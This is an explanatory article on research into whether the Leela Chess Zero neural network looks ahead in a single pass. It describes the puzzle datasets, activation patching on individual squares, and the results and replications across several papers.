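# Learned look-ahead in the Leela Chess Zero network

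## What is the Leela network, and what would it mean for it to look ahead?

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine, a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. Its developers rebuilt and then refined the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. In computer tournaments, Leela often finishes close behind Stockfish, which most of the field regards as the strongest engine.

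The engine combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes in one position and gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The search plays out candidate moves and replies, runs the network on the resulting positions, and chooses a move after many such runs. The engine as a whole therefore looks ahead, but it is much less obvious whether the network does so by itself, in a single pass over a single position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) argues that it does in some positions. The paper reports that the network represents moves the player would make later in the game, and that its choice of the present move depends on those representations.

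From here on, "Leela" and "the network" mean the neural network run once on a position, and "the engine" means the network and the tree search together. A "move" is one turn by one player, which chess players call a ply. So the 1st and 3rd moves of a line belong to the player whose turn it is, and the 2nd is the opponent's reply.

### How the engine searches

Two of the network's outputs guide the search. The policy head gives the probability for each legal move. The value head gives probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. (A further output estimates how long the game will last and plays only a small, optional part.)

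Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how the search uses them. It builds a tree of positions with the current position at the root. For every move *a* in the tree it keeps the prior P(a), which is the policy head's probability for that move, the number of visits N(a), and the mean value Q(a) of everything it has evaluated below that move. Each round starts at the root and, at every position on the way down, follows the move with the highest value of

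Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits at this position) / (1 + N(a))

The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus, weighted by c, for moves that the policy head rates highly, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often. When a round reaches a position that has no evaluation yet, the network runs on it once. The search then passes the win probability minus the loss probability back up the path, flipping the sign at each move because a gain for one side is a loss for the other. It scores checkmates and draws by rule exactly, without the network. When the search reaches its limit on time or positions, the engine plays the move at the root with the most visits.

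The search can come to favor a move to which the policy head gave a low prior. Suppose, for example, that a quiet move has a prior of 0.60, a mean value of 0.10 and 90 visits, while a sacrifice has a prior of 0.05, a mean value of 0.90 and 10 visits. With c set to 2, the quiet move scores about 0.10 + 0.13 = 0.23 and the sacrifice about 0.90 + 0.09 = 0.99. The next visits go to the sacrifice, and if its value stays high, it will end with the most visits.

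### What the network learns from the search

The same search produces the network's training data. The engine plays games against itself and runs a search in every position, with some random noise in the priors so that it also tries moves the policy head neglects. The visit counts at the root, divided by their total, become the target for the policy head. If a sacrifice ends with 450 of 500 visits, its target is 0.9, whatever prior it started from. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy

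−Σ target(a) · ln p(a)

where p(a) is the probability that the policy head gives to move *a* and the sum runs over the legal moves. The quantity is smallest when the policy head's probabilities equal the target. The value head learns from the final result of the game.

Jenner and colleagues studied a network called T82-768x15x24h. Its developers trained it on the results of searches guided by an earlier Leela model, rather than on games it generated itself. Jenner and colleagues consider the two objectives similar. In both cases, the network has to approximate in a single pass what a search reached after evaluating many positions. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used training games with 600 positions searched per move for one later generation of networks.

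The target records only the final distribution of visits, not the lines that the search examined or the reasons a tempting move failed. Training therefore rewards any internal computation that produces the right distribution. Monroe and colleagues found in early experiments that networks reached virtually the same strength whether a convolutional network (an older design that passes information between neighbouring squares) or a transformer had guided the search behind the training games. They concluded that the quality of the search matters far more than the network inside it. The training set-up does not determine how the student network reproduces that quality. The network could learn a huge number of regularities that link the look of a position to the move that tends to work there. This is plausible given earlier evidence, cited by Jenner and colleagues, that networks of this general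 type tend to add up the results of many shallow circuits. Or the network could learn to carry out some of the calculation itself, within the fixed number of steps that one pass allows.

### How strong the network is without search

The network retains much of the search's strength. The newest figures for T82 come from a late-2026 revision of the paper by Sandmann and colleagues. They had the network always play the policy head's top move and measured an Elo rating of 2268, give or take 25, on a scale where a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. The only outside opponent was another Leela policy network, whose rating was fixed at 2292 to set the scale. The other opponents were much weaker versions of T82 that chose their moves from its earlier layers. The tournament therefore mainly shows that T82 is about as strong as that one outside network.

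Sandmann and colleagues also let T82 play on the chess site Lichess. By 28 October 2026 it had played 959 games there, all against other bots, and had ratings of 2306 in bullet (the fastest games), 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid, each with a margin of 45. It solved 88.6% of a standard set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one clearly best line.

These ratings are well below the one often quoted for the network. Jenner and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Leela's policy network "reaches a rating over 2600 on Lichess". That rating came from a bot running a different, slightly smaller Leela network, and they expected T82 to be somewhat stronger. The later measurements do not support that expectation, but the two bots played different opponents at different times, so their ratings are not directly comparable. A player rated in the low 2000s is still far stronger than most amateurs.

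A program can also play without a tree by trying every legal move, running the value head on each resulting position and picking the move with the best result. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) note in the June 2024 preprint of their paper that this plays better than the policy head does. For a newer network, Monroe and colleagues report ratings of 2374 by policy and 2466 by value, with the value method using roughly twenty times the computation. But comparing the results of every move is already a one-move-deep search outside the network, so play by the policy head alone is the relevant case for look-ahead inside the network.

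T82 was the strongest network that the Leela project officially supported when Jenner and colleagues began their work, but its successors BT3 and BT4 had overtaken it by the time they published. Monroe and colleagues have since described Leela-CF, a transformer with 191 million parameters. Its ratings of 2374 and 2466, given above, come from a tournament with a different anchor, so they are not exactly comparable with T82's 2268. The puzzles offer a better comparison, since both papers used the same set of 10,000 from earlier work. Leela-CF solved 93.5% of them by policy alone. In the full engine, it added more than 100 Elo over a convolutional network of similar size, and engines built on this architecture beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. The main experiments on look-ahead, however, use the older T82, as do *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*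 (Cruz, 2025) and Sandmann and colleagues.

### Look-ahead, search and pattern recognition

Jenner and colleagues use one puzzle as a running example. White's only winning move is knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. This sequence of best moves for both sides is called the principal variation. A move's source square is the square the piece leaves, and its target square is the square where it lands. Here the 1st move's target is g6, and the 3rd move's source is d4 and its target is h4.

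A network could find the knight move by *pattern recognition*, which means choosing a move from learned features of the present position without working out what follows. In training, it has seen many positions where a knight could jump in next to a cornered king while a rook was ready to swing across, and in many of them the knight jump was right. When those features are present, the network can give the knight move a higher probability without representing a rook arriving on h4. Jenner and colleagues give the knight fork as a simple example. A knight attacking two pieces at once forms a recognisable pattern, and playing such moves on sight is often good enough.

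*Look-ahead* means representing future moves and using them to choose the current one. A network that looks ahead in this puzzle represents the rook's move to h4 internally, and it gives the knight move a high probability partly because of that representation. If the representation had no effect on the output, it would not count as look-ahead. Look-ahead in this sense can follow a single line, from the knight's move to the mate, without considering alternatives.

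*Search* is look-ahead that chooses a move by comparing several lines of play. In the puzzle, a searching network would follow the knight sacrifice to mate, follow the line from at least one other first move, such as an immediate rook to h4, and choose the sacrifice because it leads to a better result. The engine's tree search does this explicitly and stores a value for every move it has tried, but a network would have to do it within a single pass.

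All three processes produce the same move, knight to g6, so neither playing strength nor a high puzzle score can distinguish them. A small change to the position could, at least in principle, distinguish them. If a piece is added where it stops the rook from giving mate, the position looks much the same but the line no longer works. A network relying on a crude pattern would still play the sacrifice. A finer pattern might include the detail that changed, which is one reason the boundary between these categories is disputed.

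Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead. They write that they did not test whether it compares different lines, and they do not suggest that it looks ahead in every position. Strong human players also play many positions without calculating.

### From 64 squares to a move

Evidence for look-ahead has to come from inside the network, and Leela's design makes its internals unusually easy to navigate. T82 is a transformer, like large language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate list of numbers for each. Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token. T82 keeps 768 numbers for each square and has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each, dimensions that are given in its full name. Jenner and colleagues report about 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million for the same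 network.

The input for a square records which of the twelve kinds of piece stands on it, if any, along with general facts such as castling rights. It also includes a fixed code of 64 numbers that marks which squares some piece could reach from there in one move. The network always receives the board from the perspective of the player whose turn it is, so it doesn't have to learn separately that White and Black play by the same rules. A first transformation turns the input for each square into that square's initial 768 numbers.

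Those numbers are the start of the square's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads and updates. A layer updates it twice. First an attention step brings in information from other squares, and then a feed-forward step processes each square separately. If h is the stack of all 64 vectors, the two steps are

h′ = LayerNorm(2.34 · h + attention(h))

new h = LayerNorm(2.34 · h′ + feedforward(h′))

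where LayerNorm rescales each vector to a standard size and the factor 2.34, which follows from the number of layers, keeps training stable. Because each step adds to the old vector, what the network has computed about a square tends to stay at that square. Jenner and colleagues consistently found that activations (the numbers inside the network during a pass) relate to their own squares in meaningful ways.

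An attention head controls how much information each square takes from each other square. The square that receives information is the query, and the square that supplies it is the key. The head computes a score for each pair from their two vectors, then converts the scores for each query square into weights that add up to 1. Each of these weights is an attention entry. For instance, the entry with g6 as query and h4 as key sets how much of h4's information flows into g6 through that head. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, so the network's 360 heads have about 1.5 million in total. An experimenter can set any one of them to zero and see whether the network's move changes.

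Attention lets each square in Leela draw on every other square in any layer, whereas a token in most language models can draw only on the tokens before it. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) argue in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that this suits chess, because the game depends heavily on long-range interactions, which convolutional networks handle poorly. For example, a bishop in one corner can attack a piece in the opposite corner, and a single attention step can connect the two squares.

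Leela also has its own module, smolgen, which compresses the whole board into one vector and uses it to compute an extra term for every attention score. This term makes it harder to explain why a head attends where it does, but Jenner and colleagues could mostly set that problem aside by working with the finished attention pattern.

The original T82 receives the seven preceding positions along with the current one. Jenner and colleagues wanted to compare each position with a slightly altered copy, and it would have been difficult to invent a plausible history for every copy. Blanking out the history usually made little difference, but in some positions it changed the output a lot, for reasons they could not identify. So they trained the network a little further, until it behaved the same with and without the history. The adjusted version was as strong as the original, both on their puzzles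 and in games between the two. Cruz also uses the adjusted version, while Sandmann and colleagues mostly use the original and supply the real game history.

After the last layer, the policy head turns the 64 vectors into a choice of move. From each square's final vector it computes two new ones, a source vector for the square as a place to leave and a target vector for the square as a place to land. The raw score of a move, its logit, is the dot product of the two that belong to it:

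logit(i → j) = source vector of i · target vector of j

The head computes a logit for each of the 4,096 combinations, removes the illegal ones and gives each remaining move a probability proportional to e^logit. (Pawn promotions need extra machinery.) Adding 1 to a move's logit makes that move about 2.7 times as likely relative to any other given move.

The logit of the knight's move to g6 thus depends on the final vectors of two squares, the one where the knight stands and g6. The other 62 squares affect it only through information that earlier layers moved to those two. If the coming mate on h4 affects the choice of move, information about it must have reached those two squares by the end of the forward pass, or reached the squares of rival moves and lowered their logits.

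Because information relevant to a move has to be stored on that move's source and target squares at the end of the network, Jenner and colleagues guessed that something similar holds earlier in the network for *future* moves. Information about the rook's later move, for example, would be stored on d4 or h4 in the middle layers. The network could store a future move anywhere, and failing to find one on its own squares would not have ruled out look-ahead in some other form. But the guess gave experimenters particular squares and layers to test in a network of 109 million parameters.

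## How were the test positions chosen, and how is cause tested in them?

To test whether the network stores a future move on that move's squares, Jenner and colleagues needed positions where looking ahead would help and the line to look for was clear. They also needed a way to interfere with one square at a time and measure the effect on the network's choice.

### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

Lichess publishes a large database of puzzles, which software extracted from games between people. In each puzzle, the player to move has an advantage, and only one move keeps it. The database also lists each puzzle's principal variation. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles whose principal variation is at least three moves long. The player usually makes two of these moves, sometimes three and rarely more.

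Many of these puzzles are easy, and a network could solve them by recognising something simple, such as a fork. Leela's success on them would be weak evidence of look-ahead. To remove them, Jenner and colleagues used Little Demon 2, a convolutional network from the Leela project with only 390,000 parameters, about 280 times fewer than T82. If such a small network can find a move, simple features of the position are probably enough to find it. The researchers therefore discarded every puzzle in which Little Demon 2 gives more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves. For example, the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6 stays in the set only if Little Demon 2 gives at most 10% to the knight move in the starting position and at most 10% to the rook's mating move after the pawn takes the knight.

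Lichess also rates each puzzle by how often people fail it, but Jenner and colleagues preferred the small network because puzzles that are hard for people may not be hard for neural networks. Their method also works in areas where nobody has collected human ratings.

They then kept only the puzzles in which Leela gives at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves. Leela receives each position as a separate input, so to check the rook move they ran it on the position after the knight and the pawn had moved. This filter guarantees that Leela plays the right first move and would find the follow-up once it reached that position. It doesn't show that Leela represents the follow-up while it is still choosing the first move. The experiments test this by intervening only on the pass over the starting position.

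The experiments use puzzles that Leela solves because they look for one particular line inside the network. The correct line is the obvious one to look for when Leela solves a puzzle, but when it fails, it may be representing any of many wrong lines. Jenner and colleagues went further in the June 2024 preprint, saying there was no reason to expect the network to represent the best line when it fails a puzzle. The published version drops this claim, which has not held up well, since Sandmann and colleagues later found that Leela represents the correct line in many puzzles it gets wrong.

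The opponent's reply also has to be predictable, so Jenner and colleagues discarded puzzles in which Little Demon 2 gives the 2nd move a probability below 50%. If Black had three reasonable answers to the knight move, White's 3rd move would depend on Black's choice, and nobody could predict it from the starting position, however well they calculated. The player's own moves need no such check, because the database already guarantees that only one of them wins at each step.

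About 22,500 puzzles survive, or one in forty. Most of the others drop out because Little Demon 2 can solve them.

Published descriptions of the dataset disagree about the cutoffs, which matters to anyone rebuilding it. Cruz reuses these puzzles in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, but writes that Little Demon 2 must give less than 5% to the 1st move and more than 70% to the reply, with no condition on the player's later moves. The two descriptions can't both be right about the same puzzles, though each filter has the same purpose in both. When Sandmann and colleagues applied the original criteria again, they got 23,601 solved puzzles, about 5% more than Jenner and colleagues.

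### Sacrifices, and a way to label puzzles

The filters also changed the mix of puzzles in the dataset. The 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square in 47% of the original puzzles and 83% of the filtered ones, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it on the square where it was just placed. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices pass the filters more often because they are harder for the small network to find. The requirement of a predictable reply probably also favors sacrifices, since capturing a piece that has just been offered is an easy move to predict.

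These percentages imply that about 4.4% of the puzzles with a shared square passed the filters, compared with 0.8% of the rest. The signs of look-ahead are also generally much stronger in puzzles with a shared square, so an average over the whole dataset mostly describes sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues report the two groups separately in an appendix.

Cruz divides the puzzles more finely, with a label that shows which moves share a target square. The first target square is numbered 1, and each new square gets the next number. In the running example, the knight lands on g6, the pawn captures on g6 and the rook lands on h4, so the label is 112. If instead a queen gives check on e8, the king steps to h7 and the queen mates on h5, the label is 123 because all three squares are different.

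Longer lines work the same way. In an 11223 puzzle, the player gives up a piece on one square and another on a second square, then moves to a third. An M before the label marks a line that contains checkmate and an N marks one that doesn't, so the running example is an M112. The labels ignore source squares because Cruz found that patching them had negligible effects. Jenner and colleagues count a five-move puzzle such as 11234 as a shared-square puzzle, but Cruz's stricter split by length keeps it apart from the three-move 112 puzzles.

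Cruz built two further datasets. One has about 2,200 puzzles with lines of exactly seven moves. Long puzzles are scarce, so Cruz relaxed the filter, letting Little Demon 2 give the first move a probability of up to 20% and setting no condition on the reply. The other dataset is for testing whether Leela weighs two lines against each other. In each puzzle, Leela must give at least 30% to each of two different first moves and at least 70% to each of the next two moves in both lines. Cruz excluded lines that end in checkmate and lines whose important squares overlap. Of the 4,062,423 puzzles in the full Lichess database, 609 met all the conditions.

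### Making the altered positions

The main causal test is activation patching, which replaces part of the network's activity on one position with its activity on another. The second position should look almost the same as the first but have a different best move. If the two were very different, nearly every activation would differ, and replacing one would show nothing specific to look-ahead.

Jenner and colleagues automatically generated candidates that each differ from the puzzle by one change. They added a pawn of either colour, removed a pawn, or moved some other piece to an empty square. After they discarded illegal positions, a typical puzzle still had a few hundred candidates.

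They then kept a candidate only if it met these conditions:

- Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10%. If the move is still good in the altered position, patching has no reason to affect it.
- Little Demon 2's log-odds for that move (a measure explained below) fall by no more than 0.2. This rules out obvious changes, such as an enemy pawn placed where it can simply capture the piece that lands on the target square.
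- The position does not become much better for the player. Leela's probability of winning minus its probability of losing may rise by at most 0.1. Otherwise the original move might look worse only because some other move had become excellent, for instance because the enemy queen now stands where the player can take it.

From the candidates that were left, they chose the one that changed Little Demon 2's output least. To measure the change, they compared its probabilities for all moves before and after the alteration, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, the divergence is

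½ Σ P(a) · ln(P(a)/M(a)) + ½ Σ Q(a) · ln(Q(a)/M(a))

where the sums run over the moves *a*. It is zero when the two sets are identical, and it grows as they move apart.

The change lowers the probability Leela gives the correct move from at least 50% to under 10%, but it barely affects the small network. Little Demon 2 gives that move 10% or less to begin with, and the largest permitted fall is from 10% to 8.3%. In the running example, the change is on h6, a square on the file along which the rook gives mate.

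A pawn added to the current board would be missing from the seven boards before it, so Jenner and colleagues used the version of T82 that they had retrained to work without the board history. The retraining could have altered the mechanism they wanted to study. Their evidence that it didn't is informal. Some attention heads that they had already interpreted still seemed to function the same way afterwards.

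### Patching one square

With an altered position in hand, the test runs as follows.

1. Run Leela on the altered position and save the vector in every square's residual stream after every layer.
2. Run Leela on the original position up to a chosen layer, say layer 10.
3. Replace the vector of one square, say h4, with the saved vector for that square and layer. The other 63 squares keep their own values.
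4. Let the remaining layers and the policy head run as usual.
5. Compare the probability of the correct move with its probability in an undisturbed run.

Covering every square after every layer takes 64 × 15 = 960 such runs for each puzzle.

Before the first layer, the inputs for the two positions differ only on the squares where the board changed, which in the running example is just h6. Attention then carries information from h6 to other squares, and their vectors begin to differ too. If patching h4 after layer 10 makes the knight move much less likely, then the h4 vector at that point contained information about the original position that later layers depended on, and that information was different in the altered position.

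A large effect can show that a square matters, but a small effect is much less reliable evidence that it doesn't. The square might hold important information that happens to be the same in both positions, so replacing it changes nothing. Cruz also warns that patching can miss information spread over several parts of the network, since replacing any one part leaves the others intact.

An experimenter can also apply the same procedure to smaller parts of the network, such as by replacing the output of a single attention head instead of a square's whole vector. A related test, zero-ablation, sets an activation or an attention entry to zero and needs no altered position.

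### Measuring the effect in log-odds

Jenner and colleagues measure each effect by how far it lowers the log-odds of the correct move. If *p* is the move's probability, then

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

log-odds reduction = log-odds before patching − log-odds after patching

Jenner and colleagues found that patching the 3rd move's target square after layer 10 reduced log-odds by 1.88 on average. A reduction of that size would take a move from a probability of 50% to about 13%. A probability of 50% has log-odds of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the reduction brings the log-odds to −1.88. The odds are then e^−1.88 ≈ 0.153, and the probability is 0.153 / 1.153 ≈ 0.13.

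The same reduction takes a move that starts at 90% down to 58%, but one that starts at 99% only down to 94%. In every case it divides the odds by about 6.6. Changes in probability would understate the effect on a move that starts near 100%, because the network's support for the move can fall a lot while its probability barely changes. The drawback of using log-odds is that a large reduction does not always change the move that the network plays. At 94%, the correct move is still the top choice by a wide margin.

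The cutoffs for altered positions also help to judge the size of an effect. A drop from 50% to 10% is a reduction of about 2.2 in log odds, so changing the whole input lowers the correct move's log odds by at least that much in every puzzle. The average reduction must be larger, since 50% is the lowest probability that Leela gives the correct move in any of the original positions. A reduction of 1.88 from a single square is large by comparison, though it's probably well short of the full effect of the altered board.

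Cruz uses two sign conventions for the log-odds change, which matters when comparing the papers. An appendix defines the change as the patched value minus the original, so a harmful intervention gives a negative number, but the plots show reductions, so the same intervention gives a positive one.

### What the selection allows

Jenner and colleagues kept puzzles that Leela solves and a tiny network doesn't, then chose alterations that disrupted Leela but not the tiny network. An obvious objection is that they searched for look-ahead only where they expected to find it, so results favouring some sophisticated mechanism would not be very surprising.

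However, the filters use only the outputs of the two networks, not what happens inside Leela, so they do not select for the result itself. Jenner and colleagues set the thresholds after looking at a few puzzles by hand and say they did not tune them on interpretability results. Sandmann and colleagues likewise write that neither of their puzzle sets "filters for the presence of look-ahead mechanisms". One set contains solved puzzles, and the other contains 8,648 "forgotten" ones, where Leela finds the right move in a middle layer and then drops it. The main comparison is also between squares within the same puzzle. Choosing difficult puzzles may make all effects larger, but it gives no general reason why patching h4 should matter more than patching another square.

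The reply is less convincing for the altered positions. An alteration that ruins the knight sacrifice but barely affects Little Demon 2's output probably stops the rook from mating on h4. This changes something about h4, so a network that had only learned to play this sacrifice when h4 is available would also react when an experimenter patches that square. Filtering with Little Demon 2 does little to rule this out, because a network with 390,000 parameters can hold only a limited stock of patterns. The filter removes puzzles that simple patterns can solve, but Leela has 109 million parameters and could have learned far more detailed ones.

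If the experiments do detect look-ahead, these puzzles are enough to show that it exists, even though they are unusual, because a small number of clear cases would suffice. Jenner and colleagues called the findings "an existence proof of learned look-ahead" in their preprint, but changed this to "clear evidence" in the published version.

These puzzles can't be used to estimate how common look-ahead is, because the 22,500 puzzles are 2.5% of a set that was already tactical, and most positions in a game are not puzzles. When later experiments find an effect in 10% or 60% of puzzles, that percentage applies to the filtered puzzles and can't be generalized to Leela's play. The sample is large enough to make the statistical error small (the average of 1.88 has a margin of 0.04), but that margin covers only chance variation within the filtered set. Jenner and colleagues caution that unknown systematic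 errors might be far larger.

The filters are also not evidence that look-ahead is rare. Leela may well look ahead in some of the easy puzzles that Jenner and colleagues discarded, even though a simpler method would solve them. Quiet positions are harder to study this way because they often have several good moves and replies, leaving no single future line whose squares an experimenter could patch.

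## Which squares does the choice of move depend on?

If Leela stores future moves on their own squares, then replacing the vectors of those squares should hurt its choice of the 1st move more than replacing others does. Jenner and colleagues tested this by replacing one square's vector at a time, after each layer, with the vector from an altered position. Three squares matter most, each at a different depth in the network: the square where the altered position differs from the original, the 3rd move's target and the 1st move's target.

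### From h6 to h4 to g6

In the running example, the knight lands on g6, the rook gives mate on h4, and the altered square is h6.

Patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, because replacing the h6 vector at the very start amounts to giving Leela the altered position. As attention spreads the difference to other squares, the effect of patching h6 gradually shrinks.

In the middle layers, h4 has the largest effect. By then, the h4 vector must contain something about the original position that differs in the altered one, and later layers must use it when they rate a knight move to another square.

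In the late layers, patching g6 has the largest effect. This is also unsurprising, because the knight move's logit is computed from g6 and one other square. After the last layer, a patch on h4 could change only the logits of moves that start or end on h4, such as an immediate rook to h4. It could affect the knight move's probability only by making those moves more or less likely.

The main evidence for look-ahead therefore comes from the middle layers. The set-up guarantees that the altered square, h6, matters early, and the policy head's design makes the first move's target, g6, matter late, but neither gives h4 a special role in between. Much of the information the knight move depends on still seems to pass through h4, where the rook will land two moves later. If Leela had passed the information about h6 straight to g6, patching h4 would have had little effect. Some of it moves from h4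 to g6 through L12H12, an attention head in layer 12.

### How much the 3rd move's target matters

The same sequence appears in the averages over the dataset. Patching the 3rd move's target square has an especially clear effect at layer 10 (the eleventh of 15 layers, numbered from 0), where it produces the average log-odds reduction of 1.88 mentioned earlier.

For comparison, Jenner and colleagues patched each of the 61 squares other than the three special ones, one at a time, and averaged the largest effect from each puzzle. At layer 10 this average was a reduction of 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 37%, whereas a reduction of 1.88 would lower it to 13%.

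This is a strict test because the principal variation determines the 3rd move's target square before any patching, while the square it is compared with is whichever of 61 squares had the largest effect in that puzzle. Suppose only one of the 61 squares had any effect in each puzzle, the effect was always 0.55, and each square was the one with the effect equally often. The average of the maxima would be 0.55, but the average effect of any given square would be only about 0.01.

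The 61 squares also include some that a chess player would expect to matter. In the example, these are the square of Black's king, the rook's starting square on d4 and the rest of the h-file. If Leela's choice usually depended as heavily on one of them as on h4, the maximum over the 61 squares would usually have been at least as large as the value for h4.

The comparison also suggests that the larger effect isn't just a result of mixing two positions. A patched run combines 63 squares from one position with one square from another, which never happens in training and might itself disturb the output. But patching any of the other squares creates a mismatch too, and even the most harmful of those patches has a much smaller effect on average. This doesn't rule out the mismatch as a cause, since the h4 vector may change more between the two positions than most others do.

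The experiment shows that Leela would favour the 1st move less strongly without the information stored at the 3rd move's target square. It doesn't show how Leela computed that information or exactly what it is. The h4 vector might represent the rook's mating move as part of a line, or only that a rook on h4 would have a clear path towards the king. A patch would disturb either one.

What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Jenner and colleagues put vectors from the altered position into the original one, which tests whether Leela needs the original information. The reverse experiment would put the original h4 vector into a run on the altered position, to test whether the information on h4 is enough by itself to restore the knight move.

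### The same test on the value head

The June 2024 preprint covers only the policy head. In the published version, Jenner and colleagues repeat their interventions with the value head, measuring the change in

ln(p(win) / (1 − p(win)))

where p(win) is the value head's probability that the player wins. They expected similar results because the two heads share the whole body of the network and the policy head itself is very small. The results were indeed similar overall, including those for patching squares.

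The fall in the value head's estimate isn't independent evidence of look-ahead, because the two heads share a body that does most of the computation. It does help rule out an explanation specific to the policy head. Patching h4 could in principle lower the knight move's probability just by raising the logits of rival moves to h4. The value head doesn't rate moves, so competition between moves can't directly explain the fall in its estimate. It also reads the board differently, in a way that doesn't favor the squares of the 1st move. It compresses each square's final vector to 32 numbers, joins the results for all 64 squares into one list of 2,048 numbers, and computes the probabilities of win, draw and loss from that list.

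The one new finding was that L14H3, an attention head in the last layer, seems very important to the value head. L12H12 still matters about as much to the value head as it does to the policy head, and disabling it lowers the log-odds of a win by 0.49.

### Replication on the original network

In the late-2026 revision of their paper, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching experiment on their own set of 23,601 solved puzzles. They found suitable altered positions for 20,670 of them. They then excluded puzzles where the groups of squares overlap, for instance because the altered square is also the target of a move in the principal variation, which left 12,080. In the excluded puzzles, a large effect in the early layers would be an artifact of the set-up.

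As before, patching the 3rd move's target had unusually large effects in the middle to late layers, and these faded after layer 11 as the 1st move's target became more important.

The replication by Sandmann and colleagues is most useful for checking whether retraining T82 to ignore the board history had changed the mechanism, because they used the original network with the real history. They paired each altered position with the history of the unaltered one, so no legal move led from the last board in the history to the current one. They therefore repeated the patching in two other ways, once with every history slot showing the current position and once with the retrained network. Both gave the same qualitative results.

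Their comparison is easier to pass than the original in one respect. They group the 3rd move's target with the targets of all later moves and take the largest effect in the group, so a five-move puzzle gets up to three chances to show a large effect instead of one. They also describe excluding overlapping squares as part of the original method, but Jenner and colleagues say their averages cover the entire dataset. Comparing the effect sizes would require establishing which puzzles the figure of 1.88 includes.

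Sandmann and colleagues give the same puzzle cutoffs as Cruz. Both later papers build on the original code, so that code may well use these cutoffs rather than the ones Jenner and colleagues published. The replication also uses the same puzzle source and the same family of altered positions. It shows that the result is robust to changes in the procedure, but not that it would hold for other networks or ordinary positions.

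The average could also include many puzzles in which the 3rd move's target plays no part. Sandmann and colleagues test puzzles individually, counting look-ahead as present if patching the 3rd move's target lowers the correct move's log-odds by more than the 95th percentile of the effects from patching a random square. Only about 5% of random squares pass this test. The 3rd move's target passed in 85.9% of 5,597 forgotten puzzles, in which Leela finds the right move in a middle layer and then drops it. This suggests that, at least in these puzzles, the average effect doesn't come from a small minority of extreme cases. But patching most squares has little effect, so a square can pass the test without having a large effect.

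### When the reply lands on another square

Patching squares has much weaker effects in puzzles where the first and second moves land on different squares, but Jenner and colleagues found a qualitatively similar pattern.

These puzzles make up only 17% of the dataset, so they have little influence on the overall average. If the figure of 1.88 covers both groups in their full proportions, the average for these puzzles could be anywhere from zero to just under 1.88, and the average for puzzles with a shared square would vary by less than 0.4. That average would be about 2.27 (1.88 / 0.83) if these puzzles showed no effect at all, and would approach 1.88 as the two groups' averages became equal.

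Jenner and colleagues suggest that some parts of Leela may specialise in sacrifices, which make up much of the shared-square group. A simpler possible explanation is that giving up a knight is usually a bad move without a good follow-up, so nearly all the reason to play it comes from that follow-up. A move that doesn't lose a piece may have other merits, such as a check or a threat, which would still favour it after an experimenter disturbed the square of the 3rd move.

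In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz splits the puzzles further and finds a more detailed pattern. The effect of patching a later move by the player depends on how its target relates to the targets of the two moves before it:

| Where the last three moves land | Three-move label | Effect of patching the last target |
|---|---|---|
| The first two share a square, the last is elsewhere | 112 | Strong |
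| All three land on different squares | 123 | Moderate |
| The last two share a square | 122 | Weak |

Cruz proposes this pattern for the 5th and 7th moves as well as the 3rd. The weak result for the last row is surprising. In a 122 puzzle, the opponent moves a piece to a new square and the player captures it there, so two future moves land on the patched square. If squares on the principal variation mattered just because future moves land on them, this one should matter at least as much as the others.

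### The opponent's reply and the source squares

Patching the squares of the 2nd move has little effect, and the same is true of patching source squares. These results do not fit the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which Leela represents every move of the line on both its source and its target square.

The 2nd move is hard to study in most of the puzzles because it lands on the same square as the 1st. In the running example, patching g6 disturbs whatever Leela stores there about both the knight's arrival and the pawn's capture, so the two effects can't be separated. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked at the puzzles where the two moves have different targets. In these puzzles, the 2nd move's target is one of the "other squares", so its average effect can't exceed the average of the largest effect among these squares in each puzzle. Even that average was much smaller than the effect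 of the 1st move's target. Cruz likewise found no significant direct effect of the 2nd or 4th move in any group of puzzles where that move had its own target square.

Jenner and colleagues offer two possible explanations but do not choose between them. One is that the reply is usually obvious in this dataset, which kept only puzzles with a predictable second move. If the pawn's capture on g6 is just as obvious in the altered position, Leela may represent it the same way in both runs, so patching would change nothing.

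The other explanation is that removing the opponent's best reply from Leela's calculation shouldn't lower its evaluation of the first move. Capturing the knight is Black's best answer, so any other answer would leave White at least as well off. Even if a patch removed the capture entirely, the knight move could keep its high probability. This explanation is weaker when the follow-up depends on the reply. A sacrifice often succeeds because the capture draws a defender away or opens a line, and without the capture in its calculation, the network would have no basis for predicting the mate.

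Cruz trained probes, small models that read information out of the activations, and they recovered information about the squares of the 2nd and 4th moves. Cruz suggests that Leela may use this information indirectly, in a way that patching doesn't easily capture. The small effect of patching is thus not evidence that Leela ignores the reply.

Jenner and colleagues found that Leela seems to keep most of the relevant information on target squares rather than source squares, for both the 1st and 3rd moves. Cruz's patching results agree. The result for source squares is odder because the policy head treats a move's two squares alike, and changing either square's vector can lower the move's logit. Jenner and colleagues don't know the reason for the difference.

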